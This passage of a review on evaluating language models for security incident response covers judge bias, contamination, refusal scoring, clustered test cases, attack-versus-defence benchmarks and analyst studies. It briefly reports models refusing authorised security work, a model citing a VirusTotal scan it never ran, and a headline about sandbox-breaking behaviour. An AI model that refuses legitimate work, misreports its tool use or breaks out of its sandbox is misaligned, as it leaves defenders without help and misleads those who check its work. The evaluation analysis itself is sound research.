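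*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) reports that hiding the name of the model that wrote an answer removed only about 8% of judge models' preference for their own answers in a medical test. Judges seem to favour answers that resemble their own, even when the author's name is hidden.

Several judges from different developers work better than one. Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote of five judges from different model families was at least as accurate as any single judge and showed less self-preference, though some remained. SecRespond also used judges from three developers, and each pair gave identical marks on 72–75% of the checkpoints. This agreement is reassuring, but judges trained on similar text may make the same mistakes.

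Researchers can check for such mistakes by having people mark a sample of the answers. SentinelLABS credits CyberSecEval 3 with doing this for its judge of phishing messages. Levi and colleagues tested OpenAI's o3 as a judge of answers to security questions written by 30 experts. When choosing the better of two answers, o3 agreed with human experts 80% of the time, and over 90% when it also had reference documents chosen by experts. This is good evidence for giving judges reference material. But a judge with high average agreement could still favour answers from its own model family, so the sample should include some of those answers.

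Fixed answers avoid the problem because a program can compare an account name or a file path with the ground truth and give the same mark every time. This is why Begimher and colleagues replaced a model judge with a word-matching program to compare findings in SIR-Bench. However, fixed answers bring back the risk of parsing errors, and they don't suit questions with several good answers, such as how to contain an attack.

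A judge that reads only the final report can't tell whether the model did the work the report describes. Elastic, which makes software for searching security logs, gives the example of a model that calls a malicious program clean, citing a result from VirusTotal, a file-scanning service it never contacted. Elastic's test therefore records every tool the model uses and the details of each request.

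SentinelLABS objects more broadly that these tests measure isolated tasks, when a security team needs to know whether a model shortens the time it takes to detect and contain an attack and repair the damage. Better judging wouldn't answer this objection.

### Cases the model may have seen

Even perfect marking can't correct for contamination. The developers of Primus-Reasoning used CTIBench questions deliberately, but contamination also happens by accident. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) describes how people copy new tests into code repositories, forums and other datasets, where developers later collect them as training text. Restricting access to a test doesn't fully prevent this, because its contents can spread through other datasets or another model's output.

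Withholding the evidence can help reveal memorised answers. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on AI-written code, cites an experiment in which models had to name the file containing a fault after reading only a description of the problem. They were right up to 76% of the time for software projects in a well-known coding test, but no more than 53% for other projects. The same approach would suit SIABench, because a model that names the attacker's address without seeing the network traffic is far more likely to have remembered it than guessed it.

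#### Filtering and renaming

Developers can search their training data for test items. The 13-word filter that Ovadia and colleagues used ignored capital letters and punctuation, and checked for about 467,000 different sequences from the tests. Such a filter catches copies, but not rewording. Suppose a test item contains this sentence:

"The intruder created a scheduled task that restarts the remote-access program every hour."

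A training example that says "a job set up by the attacker relaunches the backdoor hourly" would pass the filter, although it contains the same information. That is a particular concern for MiST, because a language model rewrote its source documents for training. Ovadia and colleagues call for more tests with private or recent items.

Test builders can also disguise cases by paraphrasing and renaming, as Jajodia and colleagues did for SIABench, but a model can still recognise a case from the evidence.

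#### Newer cases

A model can't have memorised an incident that happened after its training ended. Yang and colleagues therefore retested models on vulnerabilities from 2025, and Jajodia and colleagues tried newer network cases. The order of the models is weak evidence against contamination, although the argument from the SIABench trial relied partly on Claude 3.5 Sonnet staying ahead of GPT-4o. If both had memorised the older cases to a similar extent, both scores would have been too high and Claude would still have been ahead.

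Newer cases are also scarce. According to *Beyond Passing Tests*, the training data of Anthropic's current models runs to June 2026, which leaves only a few months of later material. Some developers also use newer data in the final stages of training than in pretraining. Nvidia, for example, pretrained Nemotron 3 Ultra on data up to September 2025 and used data up to May 2026 in the final stages.

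The review found no stated cutoff date for the training data of the Qwen models, which are the starting point for RedSage, MiST and most of the CyberPal 2.0 models. Testers can get around this by using only cases that appeared after the finished security model was released. When people download a small model and run it themselves, their copy doesn't change, so the supply of such cases grows every month.

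#### Private and generated cases

An organisation can keep its test private, and a SOC could build one from its own closed incidents, but outsiders then can't check the answers or repeat the results. Publishing the test solves that but brings back the contamination problem. AWS based SIR-Bench on internal records and plans to release the test cases and their answers, so later models may train on them.

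Testers could also generate new cases for each round of testing. Talos produced its logs with EvidenceForge, its own open-source software, which could make a new set each time. A model might still learn patterns in the software's output that don't occur in real logs.

### How to count a refusal

Models sometimes refuse a task, which leaves no answer to mark. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,390 requests from student teams that were defending live systems in an American college competition. Three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of the requests overall, 18.9% of those about incident response, 34.3% of those about malware analysis and none of those about log analysis.

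These figures are only approximate for current models, which may behave quite differently. Campbell and colleagues also detected refusals by searching for typical phrases, which can fail in the same way as a parser. They counted vague answers as refusals.

The way a test counts refusals can decide which model scores higher. Suppose model A refuses 10 of 100 incidents and solves 72 of the other 90, while model B attempts all 100 and solves 75. Model A leads by 80% to 75% if refusals are excluded, but trails by 72% to 75% if they count as failures.

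| Scoring | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals count as failures | 72% | 75% |
| Refusals are left out | 80% | 75% |

Counting refusals as failures makes sense for a SOC choosing a model, because someone else must handle every incident the model refuses. But the result also depends on the account, since vetted defenders may get fewer refusals.

Leaving out refusals measures skill better, but two models may then be scored on different incidents, and one of them may have refused the hardest. Comparing them only on incidents that both attempted would be fairer. On SecRespond, whether Claude Opus 4.7 ranks first depends on how one refused server is scored.

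Refusals can also remove a model from the results. Talos left Anthropic's Fable out of its trial because safeguards had blocked 21 of 31 early attempts, although the account belonged to Anthropic's programme for verified security professionals. Talos explains this in its article, but someone who saw only the ranking wouldn't know why Fable was missing.

For the models that remained in the evaluation, Talos allowed a limited number of retries and included failed attempts in the time and cost. It also reported that Claude Sonnet 5 had no refusals at low or medium effort but five at max effort, so a refusal rate measured at one setting may not apply to another.

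The most useful report gives the number of refusals separately, the score calculated both ways, and the level of access. This adds one line to a table and lets readers use the figure that suits their purpose.

### When 794 cases are worth 222

A large number of cases makes a score precise only if the cases are reasonably independent. SIR-Bench's 794 cases are variations on 129 incident patterns. Two cases from the same pattern might involve different file names and regions but the same stolen key. An agent that fails one because it never checks how the key was used will probably fail the other too, so the second case adds little information.

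Statisticians measure this with the correlation between results within a group, written here as r. It is 0 if the results are unrelated and 1 if every case from a pattern always has the same result. For n cases in groups of m,

equivalent independent cases = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r)

SIR-Bench has 794 ÷ 129, or about 6.16, cases per pattern. Begimher and colleagues don't report the correlation, so suppose it is 0.5:

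794 ÷ (1 + 5.16 × 0.5) = 794 ÷ 3.58 ≈ 222

The 794 cases then carry about as much information as 222 independent ones. The margin of error depends on the square root of the number of cases, so it grows by √3.58, or about 1.9 times. Other assumptions give different answers:

| Assumed correlation | Equivalent independent cases | Margin of error multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 794 | 1.0 |
| 0.2 | 391 | 1.4 |
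| 0.5 | 222 | 1.9 |
| 1 | 129 | 2.5 |

The formula assumes that every pattern has the same number of cases. If some have far more than others, the loss of information is usually greater.

The SIR-Bench agent correctly dismissed 73.4% of 319 false alarms. The 95% margin of error would be about 4.9 percentage points if the alarms were independent, but about 9.2 points if they are related in the way assumed here. The wider margin gives a range from 64% to 83%. AWS puts human analysts at 70–80%, so the agent could be worse than, similar to or slightly better than them.

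Repeating the test doesn't help with this. Begimher and colleagues report standard deviations of 1–3 points over their ten runs, but every run used the same 129 patterns. The team could estimate the true uncertainty by drawing many random samples of whole patterns from the 129 and recalculating the score for each. It would also be sensible to keep all the cases from a pattern together when setting some aside for a final test, because otherwise developers could tune an agent on one version of an incident and test it on another.

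ExCyTIn-Bench may have the problem more severely, because its 589 test questions come from only eight attacks. With about 74 questions per attack, even a correlation of 0.05 between questions about the same attack would make them equivalent to about 127 independent questions. Small differences between models on this test therefore may not carry over to new attacks.

### A checklist for reading a score

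- Does the report name the exact model, reasoning effort, agent harness and level of access?
- Has anyone read a sample of the answers that were marked wrong?
- How many times did the testers run each model, and how bad was the worst run?
- How many separate incidents do the cases come from?
- If a model did the marking, who made it, and did people check its marks?
- Did the cases become public before the model's release?
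- How many tasks did the model refuse, and how does the score count them?
- Does the test include harmless activity, so that a model loses marks for treating everything as an attack?

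## Comparisons with general and offensive ability

Most published scores for new language models measure coding, general reasoning or hacking. If those scores predicted incident-response ability, a SOC could choose a model from existing rankings without building its own test.

Incident-response competence is likely to be somewhat related to general and offensive ability. Investigators write database queries and shell commands, as programmers do, and they need to know the same techniques as attackers. But an attacker needs only one route that works and usually finds out at once whether it did. An investigator has to account for everything the attacker did, and gets no signal after missing something, such as a second scheduled task.

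General ability clearly matters at the low end. On SIABench, the smallest Llama 3.1 model failed nearly every question, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered most of them. It is much less clear whether general scores can rank the leading models, or whether security training adds anything those scores don't measure.

### How much extra reasoning helps

In *CyberSOCEval*, Deason, Bali and colleagues at Meta and CrowdStrike (2025) tested general models on two kinds of analysis that SOC staff rely on.

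The malware questions are based on runs of malicious Windows programs in a sandbox, an isolated computer that records what a program does. The samples included ransomware, password stealers and tools that disable security software. The model gets the sandbox's record of running programs, files and network connections, along with a multiple-choice question about it. For the threat-intelligence questions, the model gets the pages of a published report on an attack, usually as images. Some of these questions require several steps, such as connecting an attacker to a malicious program, the program to a software flaw, and the flaw to an industry at risk. Llama models wrote most of the questions, and security experts checked and edited every one.

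| Part | Questions | Maximum options | Random guessing | Models' scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malware analysis | 609 | 10 | 0.63% | 23–34% |
| Threat intelligence | 588 | 6 | 1.7% | 43–53% |

A question can have several correct options, and the model must select all of them and nothing else. Suppose options A, C and D are correct and the model selects A and C. It scores zero on the main measure. The researchers also report Jaccard similarity, which gives partial credit:

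similarity = options in both answers ÷ options in either answer = 2 ÷ 3 ≈ 0.67

The strict rule makes guessing nearly useless, but it also makes the models look worse than they are. A model with an independent 90% chance of judging each option correctly would get 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35% of ten-option questions right and 0.9⁶ ≈ 53% of six-option questions, almost exactly the top scores in the table. This is only a rough guide because not every question has the maximum number of options. Still, the malware scores may be lower largely because those questions have more options.

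Larger and newer models tended to do better, so general progress carries over to this work. Reasoning models such as o3 and DeepSeek-R1 did not show the large advantage they have in coding and mathematics. Deason and colleagues suggest that developers have not trained these models to reason about security and that training on security problems with worked reasoning could help.

That is plausible, but the comparison can't establish it because the reasoning models differ from the others in much more than reasoning. A fairer test would run the same model at several levels of reasoning effort. The Talos trial did this on a different task and got mixed results. The questions may also require little reasoning. Shortening the sandbox records barely changed the scores, which could mean that the researchers kept the right parts or that models answer many questions from general knowledge. One of the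 paper's example questions is which Windows function is the best sign of process injection, a way of running code inside another program. A model could answer that without seeing any record. Running the test without the records would show how common such questions are.

Giving models more input didn't always help either. Models scored 5 to 10 points higher with a report's text than with images of its pages, and adding the images to the text made little difference. On one question that depended on a picture, all six models answered correctly with the images alone, but only three did with both images and text.

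The Llama models may have an advantage on questions that other Llama models wrote. A Microsoft team found a bug in the malware test's code, so only the results corrected in October 2025 are reliable.

CyberSOCEval covers skills an investigator needs but leaves out most of incident response. The researchers hope to add a test of triage, response and mitigation. They expect this to be difficult because analysts disagree about priorities and a realistic description of a business is hard to supply. They also left evaluating Foundation-Sec-8B and other security models for later work.

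### Whether good attackers make good investigators

General models have become very good at hacking. Kovacs (2026) reports in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* that GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra beat the hardest cyber range that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had built.

Some reports contrast models' offensive ability with poor results in defence. According to Security Today's *AI Models Struggle to Defend Against Cyberattacks* (2026), Simbian's Cyber Defense Benchmark revealed a significant gap between the two. A press release on CIO Influence likewise describes the models as good at exploiting flaws but not at defence. However, Simbian's benchmark tests only defence. The reported gap comes from comparing its scores with results from unrelated hacking tests, which have different pass marks and are not scored on the same scale.

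The same results are better evidence about the difference between security knowledge and practical ability. Chona and colleagues point out that models did badly at open-ended threat hunting despite strong scores on written security tests. *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025), from the security company Alias Robotics, likewise found that security knowledge did not imply an ability to attack or defend.

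Comparing attack and defence properly requires testing the same models on both. Cisco released a benchmark for this purpose on 2 December 2026. *Sec-ACE* (Yang and Karbasi, 2026) describes 1,294 tasks and results for 28 models. The breakdown in the next table comes from a Russian news report, *GPT-6 пошла в атаку, Claude заняла оборону* ("GPT-6 went on the attack, Claude took up defence") (Antipov, 2026).

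| Kind of task | Tasks | Leading model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture-the-flag problems | 850 | GPT-6 Cyber | 78.9% |
| Attacks on running, vulnerable systems | 229 | GPT-6 Cyber | 86.9% |
| Investigations | 37, with 325 questions | Claude Opus 5.5 | 76.6% |
| Repairs to vulnerable software | 178 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 74.7% |

These counts add up to Cisco's total, and the top capture-the-flag score fits Cisco's statement that no model solved more than 79% of those problems.

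In Sec-ACE's investigation tasks, an agent examines Windows records or a phishing campaign, works out what the attacker did and answers questions that a program marks against a fixed key. The agent uses the same simple harness as in the attack tasks, with a command line and file tools. This shared harness makes Sec-ACE much better for comparing attack and investigation than two separate benchmarks. The repair tasks use a different harness, and a model judge decides whether each repair fixes the flaw. Cisco also reports whether a demonstration attack still works and whether the software passes its own hidden tests.

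GPT-6 Cyber leads in attack and Claude Opus 5.5 in investigation, but this is weak evidence that the two abilities are separate. Ten of the 28 models have no attack results, eight of them because their providers refused the tasks or do not serve the models for offensive work. Any correlation between attack and defence can therefore be calculated only from the other 18 models, which include just one of the eight with the best defence scores.

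An invented example shows how much this could matter. Six models have these scores:

| Model | Defence | Attack, if the best defenders attack well | Attack, if they attack badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45 | 40 | 40 |
| B | 40 | 50 | 50 |
| C | 55 | 60 | 60 |
| D | 50 | 70 | 70 |
| E | 70 | 80 | 40 |
| F | 75 | 90 | 50 |

If the providers of E and F block the attack tests, the testers have attack scores only for A to D and calculate a correlation of 0.60. With all six models, the correlation would be 0.90 if E and F attack well and −0.19 if they attack badly. The testers can't tell which is true from the results for A to D.

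The models missing from Sec-ACE may well be strong attackers, since providers have the most reason to restrict the models that could do the most harm. If so, the published results would hide a close connection between hacking and investigation ability. Antipov concludes that a high score in automated hacking does not guarantee a similar score in investigation. That is a sensible warning to buyers, but the results can't show how often the two scores diverge.

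The 37 investigations are also a small sample, with almost nine questions each on average. If answers within an investigation have the correlation of 0.5 assumed earlier for SIR-Bench, the 325 questions carry about as much information as 66 independent ones. The 95% margin of error on Claude's 76.6% would then be about 10 points, against 4.6 if every question were independent. The investigations make up only 3% of the 1,294 tasks, so an average over all the tasks would barely measure defensive ability.

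Even among the investigations, results varied with the type of work. The best models answered only 64.3% of the questions about hunting for threats in Windows telemetry. This score is still far above those on Simbian's benchmark, but Sec-ACE gives agents specific questions to answer.

Alias Robotics reports that AI attackers fully compromised ordinary cyber ranges, but succeeded only 0–55% of the time when the range had a defender. A score from an undefended range may therefore overstate what a model could do to a defended network.

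### Defensive work before and after a break-in

Two other indexes from autumn 2026 measure defence directly, though the term covers several jobs. GreyNoise, which records attacks on internet-connected systems, launched its AI Cyber Index in November with 46 models and 145 problems. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing firm, launched its Cyber Index in September.

| Index | Task | Kind of work |
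|---|---|---|
| GreyNoise | Network detections | Writing rules that find attacks in network traffic |
| GreyNoise | File detections | Writing rules that recognise malicious files |
| GreyNoise | Attack forensics | Investigation |
| Artificial Analysis | CWE-Bench-AA | Finding and repairing software flaws |
| Artificial Analysis | DeepsecBench-AA | Finding software flaws |
| Artificial Analysis | CyberGym-E2E-AA | Finding, reproducing and repairing memory errors |

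Only GreyNoise's attack forensics is incident response in the usual sense. The model returns a list of evidence, which a program compares with labelled records of attacks. In the detection tasks, the model writes a rule and GreyNoise marks it by running it on recorded data, so differently worded rules can both be right. These rules help a SOC notice attacks, and responders may write them during an investigation to search for other victims. But a model could write excellent rules and still be poor at working out how an intruder got in.

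GreyNoise takes its labels from its own sensors, which give it a large supply of real attacks. The sensors observe attacks on internet-facing systems, so they probably provide less information about activity deep inside a company's network. On the manufacturer's file server, for example, the main evidence was in sign-in and task records.

Artificial Analysis tests work that a company would ideally do before an incident. The models read source code and don't have to write a working attack. In CWE-Bench-AA, for instance, the model audits a real software project for a flaw in a described area, then repairs it without breaking legitimate behaviour. This is close to ordinary programming, so coding scores may predict performance on it quite well. It also resembles the last part of a remediation plan, in which responders fix the weakness the attacker used, but the model doesn't have to find out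 which weakness that was.

Artificial Analysis plans to add incident response to its index. Until it does, a high place on the index is good evidence that a model can find and repair flaws, but weak evidence that it can investigate incidents. Some of the index's features would be useful in a future incident-response test. CWE-Bench-AA and DeepsecBench-AA use private cases, which reduces contamination, and the results show safety blocks separately. GreyNoise similarly reports refusals, time and cost.

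### The dispute over security training

Defence-specialised models have shown large gains on knowledge tests, and one planner achieved 22% faster recovery in simulation. The wider argument for such models rests mainly on privacy, cost, knowledge of the field and fewer refusals. General models have better reasoning and tool use, and their developers release new versions every few months.

#### Running a model locally

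Incident logs can contain customers' names, private messages and details of unrepaired weaknesses, which some organisations can't send to an outside company. In a conference talk, Cisco (2026) also said that cloud hosting may be expensive, unpredictable or impossible. A small model can run inside the organisation instead. Alias Robotics says that its model alias2-mini fits on a Mac Mini, a small desktop computer.

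This is a good argument for a model that the organisation can download, but general models can be downloaded too. The British institute AISI tested downloadable general models on security tasks in 2026. The best, GLM-5.2 from June, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 from February on short tasks and Claude Opus 4.5 from November 2025 on longer cyber ranges. It trailed the leading closed models by four to seven months, whereas downloadable models from early to mid-2025 had trailed by six to ten. GLM-5.2 needs much more hardware than an eight-billion-parameter model, so small models keep an advantage where computing power is limited.

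Running a model locally also doesn't guarantee privacy. According to Cisco's talk, a small model with internet access might leak data or download malicious software, so the harness has to restrict what the model can access.

#### Cost and accuracy

A SOC with thousands of alerts can't afford an expensive investigation of every one. On Sec-ACE's capture-the-flag problems, the average cost per task ranged from 6 cents to $3.84, so 1,000 tasks a day would cost between $60 and $3,840. Antipov reports that the cheapest model was GPT-6 Luna, a general model, which solved 63.4% of the problems, more than any of the three most expensive models. A small specialised model therefore has to compete with cheap general models as well as with the largest ones.

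*Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (Dahiya, Nehra and colleagues, 2026) makes one of the more detailed cases for specialisation. Their company, SuperIntel, trained an open 80-billion-parameter model on security material and tested how well it could find and classify flaws in 150 pieces of code. The published rates imply that 78 were vulnerable and 72 harmless.

| Model | Flaws found and classified (of 78) | False alarms (of 72) |
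|---|---|---|
| SuperIntel's defence model | 66 | 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72 | 31 |

SuperIntel's model had the best balance of the eight tested, and it ran on one data-centre processor at 2.3 seconds per item. Few SOCs would accept 31 false alarms to find six more flaws. But the company trained its model to answer "harmless" when uncertain, and the general models may have had a lower threshold for calling code vulnerable. A clearer instruction or a few examples might have removed some of the difference. The 80-billion-parameter starting model was not among the eight, so these results don't show how much the security training added. The task was also finding flaws in code, which is different from investigating an attack.

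Dahiya and colleagues also argue that no single model can be optimised for both attack and defence, because a model trained to avoid false alarms would refuse to write attacks. That doesn't follow, because a model can be cautious about calling code vulnerable and still write a demonstration attack when an authorised user asks for one.

#### Knowledge of real attacks

Developers of general models have less access than security companies to the evidence inside real companies. CrowdStrike's *Expanding AI Benchmarks in Cybersecurity Beyond Vulnerability Discovery* argues that they lack the telemetry a security company collects from thousands of customers. CrowdStrike sells products based on that telemetry, so it has an interest in the argument, but its experiment offers some support. Khanna and colleagues' trained triage model performed much better than Claude Opus 4.6 on alerts from a single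 SOC.

However, some of that knowledge may fit into the instructions, as the automatically improved instructions in the same study suggest. According to Cisco's talk, fine-tuning a large model is less efficient than having more agents cooperate. If an organisation's rules of thumb change every few months, editing a document is much easier than retraining a model.

Cisco also promotes the visible reasoning of Foundation-Sec-8B's reasoning version. Techzine's *Cisco launches agentic security tools for autonomous AI security* says that analysts can use this reasoning to check how the model reached a conclusion, which may help with regulation. That is useful if the reasoning supports the answer, but Cisco's researchers had to penalise empty reasoning during training, so an analyst would still need to check the evidence.

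#### Refusals

A general model may refuse legitimate security work. Dahiya and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 refused authorised hacking tests in two or three of every five runs. Refusals also affect investigations. In *ИИ отказался расследовать инцидент* ("AI refused to investigate an incident"), Antipov (2026) reports a case in which Claude would not read another agent's code.

Developers can change refusal rates quickly, though. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests and that Anthropic considers its safeguards as strong as before. Vetted access can reduce refusals further. A refusal rate measured on one version of a stronger model is therefore a risky reason to choose a weaker model for several years. The current rate still matters, because a responder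 can't wait for the next version during an attack.

#### Reasoning, tools and new releases

In the closest thing to a direct comparison on incident response, the general model did better. Alias Robotics tested models on the forensics and incident-response part of Locked Shields 2026, a large cyber-defence exercise. Claude Opus 4.6, the general model, scored 79.1%, and alias2-mini scored 56%. One human team scored 80% after 72 hours of work.

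The company says that alias2-mini did in 12 hours what a team of experts did in more than 48. This claim may refer to an earlier point in the exercise, because 56% is well short of the human team's final score. A 12-hour answer could still be valuable while an attack is spreading, especially if the evidence can stay on site. But the contest compares a large general model with a small security model, so it provides little evidence about the effect of security training. It mostly shows that the training didn't make up for the difference in size and general ability.

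The pace of releases is also a problem for specialised models. A company that adapts an open model starts several months behind the leading closed ones, by AISI's estimate, and then needs time to collect data, train and test. A better starting model may appear in the meantime. For example, Qwen3-8B-Base had a higher average score than the older, security-trained Foundation-Sec-8B in Suryanto and colleagues' knowledge tests. The company can repeat its training on the new model, but must pay to do so each time.

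Microsoft's MAI-Cyber-1-Flash shows that the label "specialised" leaves much unclear about how a model's defensive ability compares with its general and offensive ability. Microsoft unveiled the model in July 2026 together with Project Perception, a system of security agents. *Microsoft Unveils First Specialized AI Security Model For Cyber Defense* (Sweezy, 2026) describes three groups of agents. Red agents look for ways into an organisation, blue agents investigate what the red agents find and decide which risks matter, and green agents repair weaknesses. People set the limits and approve high-impact actions.

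Much of that work happens before a break-in. The blue agents investigate how an intruder could get in, which is a different task from working out what one has already done. To measure what MAI-Cyber-1-Flash contributes, a tester would have to replace it with a general model of similar cost and leave the rest of the system unchanged.

### The comparison that would decide

Two existing experiments come close to a fair test of security training. Both held the starting model and harness fixed, but neither tested the broad security training used for Foundation-Sec-8B or MiST. Hammar and colleagues ran their planner with and without fine-tuning and found a large difference, but the recoveries were simulated and judged by a model. Wu and colleagues trained GPT-4o on successful investigations and found almost no change.

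Dream's larger MiST model would be a good candidate, because it started from a post-trained version of Qwen3-32B that can already follow instructions. Testers could compare four versions:

- Qwen3-32B unchanged
- Qwen3-32B with the same amount of further training, all on general material
- Qwen3-32B with the security training
- Qwen3-32B unchanged, but able to search the security documents used for training

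Testers need the version with more general training because more than three-quarters of MiST's fine-tuning data was general. Without it, they might attribute a gain to security text when it came from practice at following instructions. The version with searchable documents would show whether the knowledge has to be in the model. If it did as well as the security-trained version, a SOC could keep its documents up to date and skip the security training.

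All four versions should have the same tools, step limit and token limit, because the same model's results can change dramatically with the harness. Wiz's *Introducing AI Cyber Model Arena* found this on attack tasks, and The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* describes a similar effect on another ranking of hacking ability. Dahiya and colleagues found that general models using their native capabilities covered 4–8% of the known flaws in five web applications, and 10–19% with added security tools. Agents that followed a professional testing method found more than half of the flaws in each category, although this is a slightly different measure. The method worked with several models.

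Using the same prompt for every version could still be unfair, because the prompt may suit the format that one version learned in training. Testers should give each version the same amount of prompt tuning on practice incidents, then fix the prompts before the real test. They should also read a sample of the answers marked wrong.

The test needs far more incidents than most current benchmarks have. Suppose the security-trained version solves 20% of incidents that the unchanged version fails, and fails 10% that the unchanged version solves. The real gain is 10 percentage points. If both versions attempt the same n independent incidents, the 95% margin of error on that gain is about

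1.96 × √((0.20 + 0.10 − 0.10²) ÷ n)

With 37 incidents, as on Sec-ACE, the margin of error is about 17 points, so the test could easily miss a real gain of 10 points. With 230 incidents, the margin is about 7 points, and the test would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting it.

The incidents should be newer than all the training data and include false alarms. The test should cover triage, open investigation, the choice of containment and a repair that testers run. Security training might help a model recognise an attacker's technique without improving the repair, and one overall score would hide that difference. Sec-ACE's open framework could supply part of the setup, since it runs each task in isolation and records tool calls, tokens, time and cost.

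Comparing a security-trained model with its own starting model would measure the effect of the training. A SOC deciding what to buy also needs to compare the security-trained model with the best general models at the same total cost, including hardware, staff time and the work of checking wrong answers. If the SOC's organisation can't send logs outside, that comparison can include only general models it can run itself. A security-trained model could outperform its starting model and still do worse than a newer general model at the same price.

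## How analysts use and judge these models at work

Most tests score a model working alone. In a security operations centre, an analyst usually chooses what to ask, checks the answer and decides what to do, so the outcome depends on both the analyst and the model. Evidence about how analysts use models comes from records of their queries, interviews, and trials in which only some participants can use a model.

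### What analysts ask

The most detailed record comes from eSentire, a company that monitors other organisations' networks. In *LLMs in the SOC*, Singh, Tariq and colleagues (2025) examined 3,090 queries that 45 eSentire analysts sent to GPT-4 between May 2023 and March 2024. The analysts had volunteered, and more than half were first-tier, meaning they handle initial triage.

The largest group of queries (31%) concerned commands. Typically, an analyst pasted one in from a log and asked what it did. Another 22% were requests to write or improve text, such as an incident description, and 11% concerned code, scripts or search patterns. Of the 532 conversations with more than one query, three-quarters had only two or three.

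Only about 4% of queries asked for a verdict, such as whether something was malicious. Singh and colleagues conclude that analysts prefer evidence they can use to make their own decisions. CSIRO, the Australian research agency behind the work, gives the same interpretation in its *AI cybersecurity study*.

The set-up may partly explain that low figure. GPT-4 ran in a browser window with no access to the internet or to eSentire's systems, and company rules barred analysts from giving it confidential data. It could explain a command but couldn't check whether the accounts clerk was travelling, so analysts had little reason to ask it about the sign-in. Analysts may also have received verdicts without asking for them, because GPT-4's explanations often pointed out suspicious behaviour and suggested what to do next.

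The study covers one company and one model, and use was very uneven. One analyst sent about 600 queries, while 34 of the 45 were light users. The two most common tasks stayed the same when the researchers left out the heaviest users, so that result is fairly solid. Daily use rose from fewer than 10 queries in the first months to more than 30 in early 2024. But the researchers had no measures of speed or accuracy, so it is unknown whether the queries led to better decisions.

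### What practitioners trust a model to do

Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, interviewed 25 people from 17 organisations between January 2025 and April 2026: seven analysts, nine security engineers, six managers and three people who test defences by attacking them. All had used language models. Each listed possible uses for them, placed these on a grid of impact and feasibility, drew an ideal workflow and then argued against it. The researchers also recorded whether each claim came from experience or expectation.

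The participants named 15 uses. They rated writing incident reports as valuable and feasible, and almost all found models helpful for summarising threat intelligence. One SOC was testing a report-writing tool when interviewed and later put it into regular use. Most participants rejected using models for core decisions in detection and incident analysis. They were more open to using them for triage, especially if the models had access to past alerts, but generally wanted the model to assist an analyst rather than replace one.

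Models' output needs checking even in report writing. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes an earlier study with 18 analysts and 50 real incidents, in which fully automatic summaries often left out critical details or introduced errors. Summaries that analysts wrote with a model's help could save effort and read better.

Over-reliance worried the participants most, because an analyst who trusts a wrong answer may let an attack through. They blamed time pressure, fatigue, persuasive explanations and a weaker sense of personal responsibility. One manager expected people to skip a check once, find that nothing went wrong, and gradually stop checking. Some participants also thought that only experts could reliably spot a model's mistakes, which is a problem because junior analysts are supposed to benefit most from the models.

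A majority wanted models to lean towards false alarms and leave the final check to people. That is reasonable if analysts can catch the extra mistakes and have time to do so, which is doubtful where harmless alerts far outnumber attacks.

Many participants found general models too generic and called for security-specific tools. One manager's model kept flagging the nightly backups as data theft, because large encrypted transfers at night look suspicious to anyone who doesn't know the schedule. Training on security text wouldn't fix this, since no public document gives that company's backup schedule. When an engineer used a model to write detection rules, it mixed up details of security products. Better training data or access to the product manuals might help with that problem.

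The interviews are good evidence that general chatbots lack things SOCs need, but they don't show that a defence-specialised model would do better. Thurner and colleagues suggest comparing general models with models that use a SOC's own logs and past incidents. They caution that the participants are experts in security, not in language models, and may have misjudged the causes of some failures. Nearly all the participants mentioned letting a model look up relevant documents as a remedy, but only one had used this.

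### Trials with and without a model

Controlled trials can measure what the interviews can't, though companies that sell the tools have run or co-written most of them.

*Bridging Expertise Gaps* (Tariq, Singh and colleagues, 2025), from CSIRO, is the independent exception. None of its participants was a professional analyst. One group classified network traffic as normal or an intrusion, first alone and then with GPT-4. Another classified emails both alone and with a small Llama model, in either order.

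*Randomized Controlled Trials for Microsoft Copilot for Security* (Edelman, Bono and colleagues, 2024) describes Microsoft's first trials of Security Copilot, the company's assistant for security staff. Outside participants, half of whom had Copilot, were asked to summarise an incident, analyse a script, write an incident report and choose a response. Windows Central's *Microsoft's Security Copilot is helping cyber responders be 73% more accurate* gives the results for people new to the job, and Microsoft's *The AI-powered CISO* gives those for professionals.

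In a later Microsoft trial, *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025), 167 outside analysts each judged 25 emails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious. The security company Dropzone AI tested its own agent with the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, which published the results as *Beyond the Hype* (2025).

| Trial | Participants | Accuracy without → with help | Time with help |
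|---|---|---|---|
| Tariq and colleagues, network traffic | 24 non-professionals | F1 0.65 → 0.77 | no comparison |
| Tariq and colleagues, emails | 34 non-professionals | F1 0.81 → 0.84 | no comparison |
| Edelman and colleagues, newcomers | new to security work | 44% better | 26% less |
| Edelman and colleagues, professionals | experienced | 7% better | 22% less |
| Bono, emails | 167 analysts in three groups | F1 0.53 → 0.93, partly calculated | no significant difference for the whole queue |
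| Cloud Security Alliance, cloud storage alert | 148 for both alerts | 86% → 97% | 45% less |
| Cloud Security Alliance, failed-login alert | the same 148 | 81% → 85% | 61% less |

Every trial favours the model, but the size of the benefit is uncertain. In Tariq and colleagues' traffic task, each person judged only two samples alone and two with help. The assisted samples always came second, so practice may explain some of the gain. Microsoft's percentages are relative, so the absolute gain depends on the starting score. A 44% improvement could mean a rise from 40% to 58% or from 60% to 86%.

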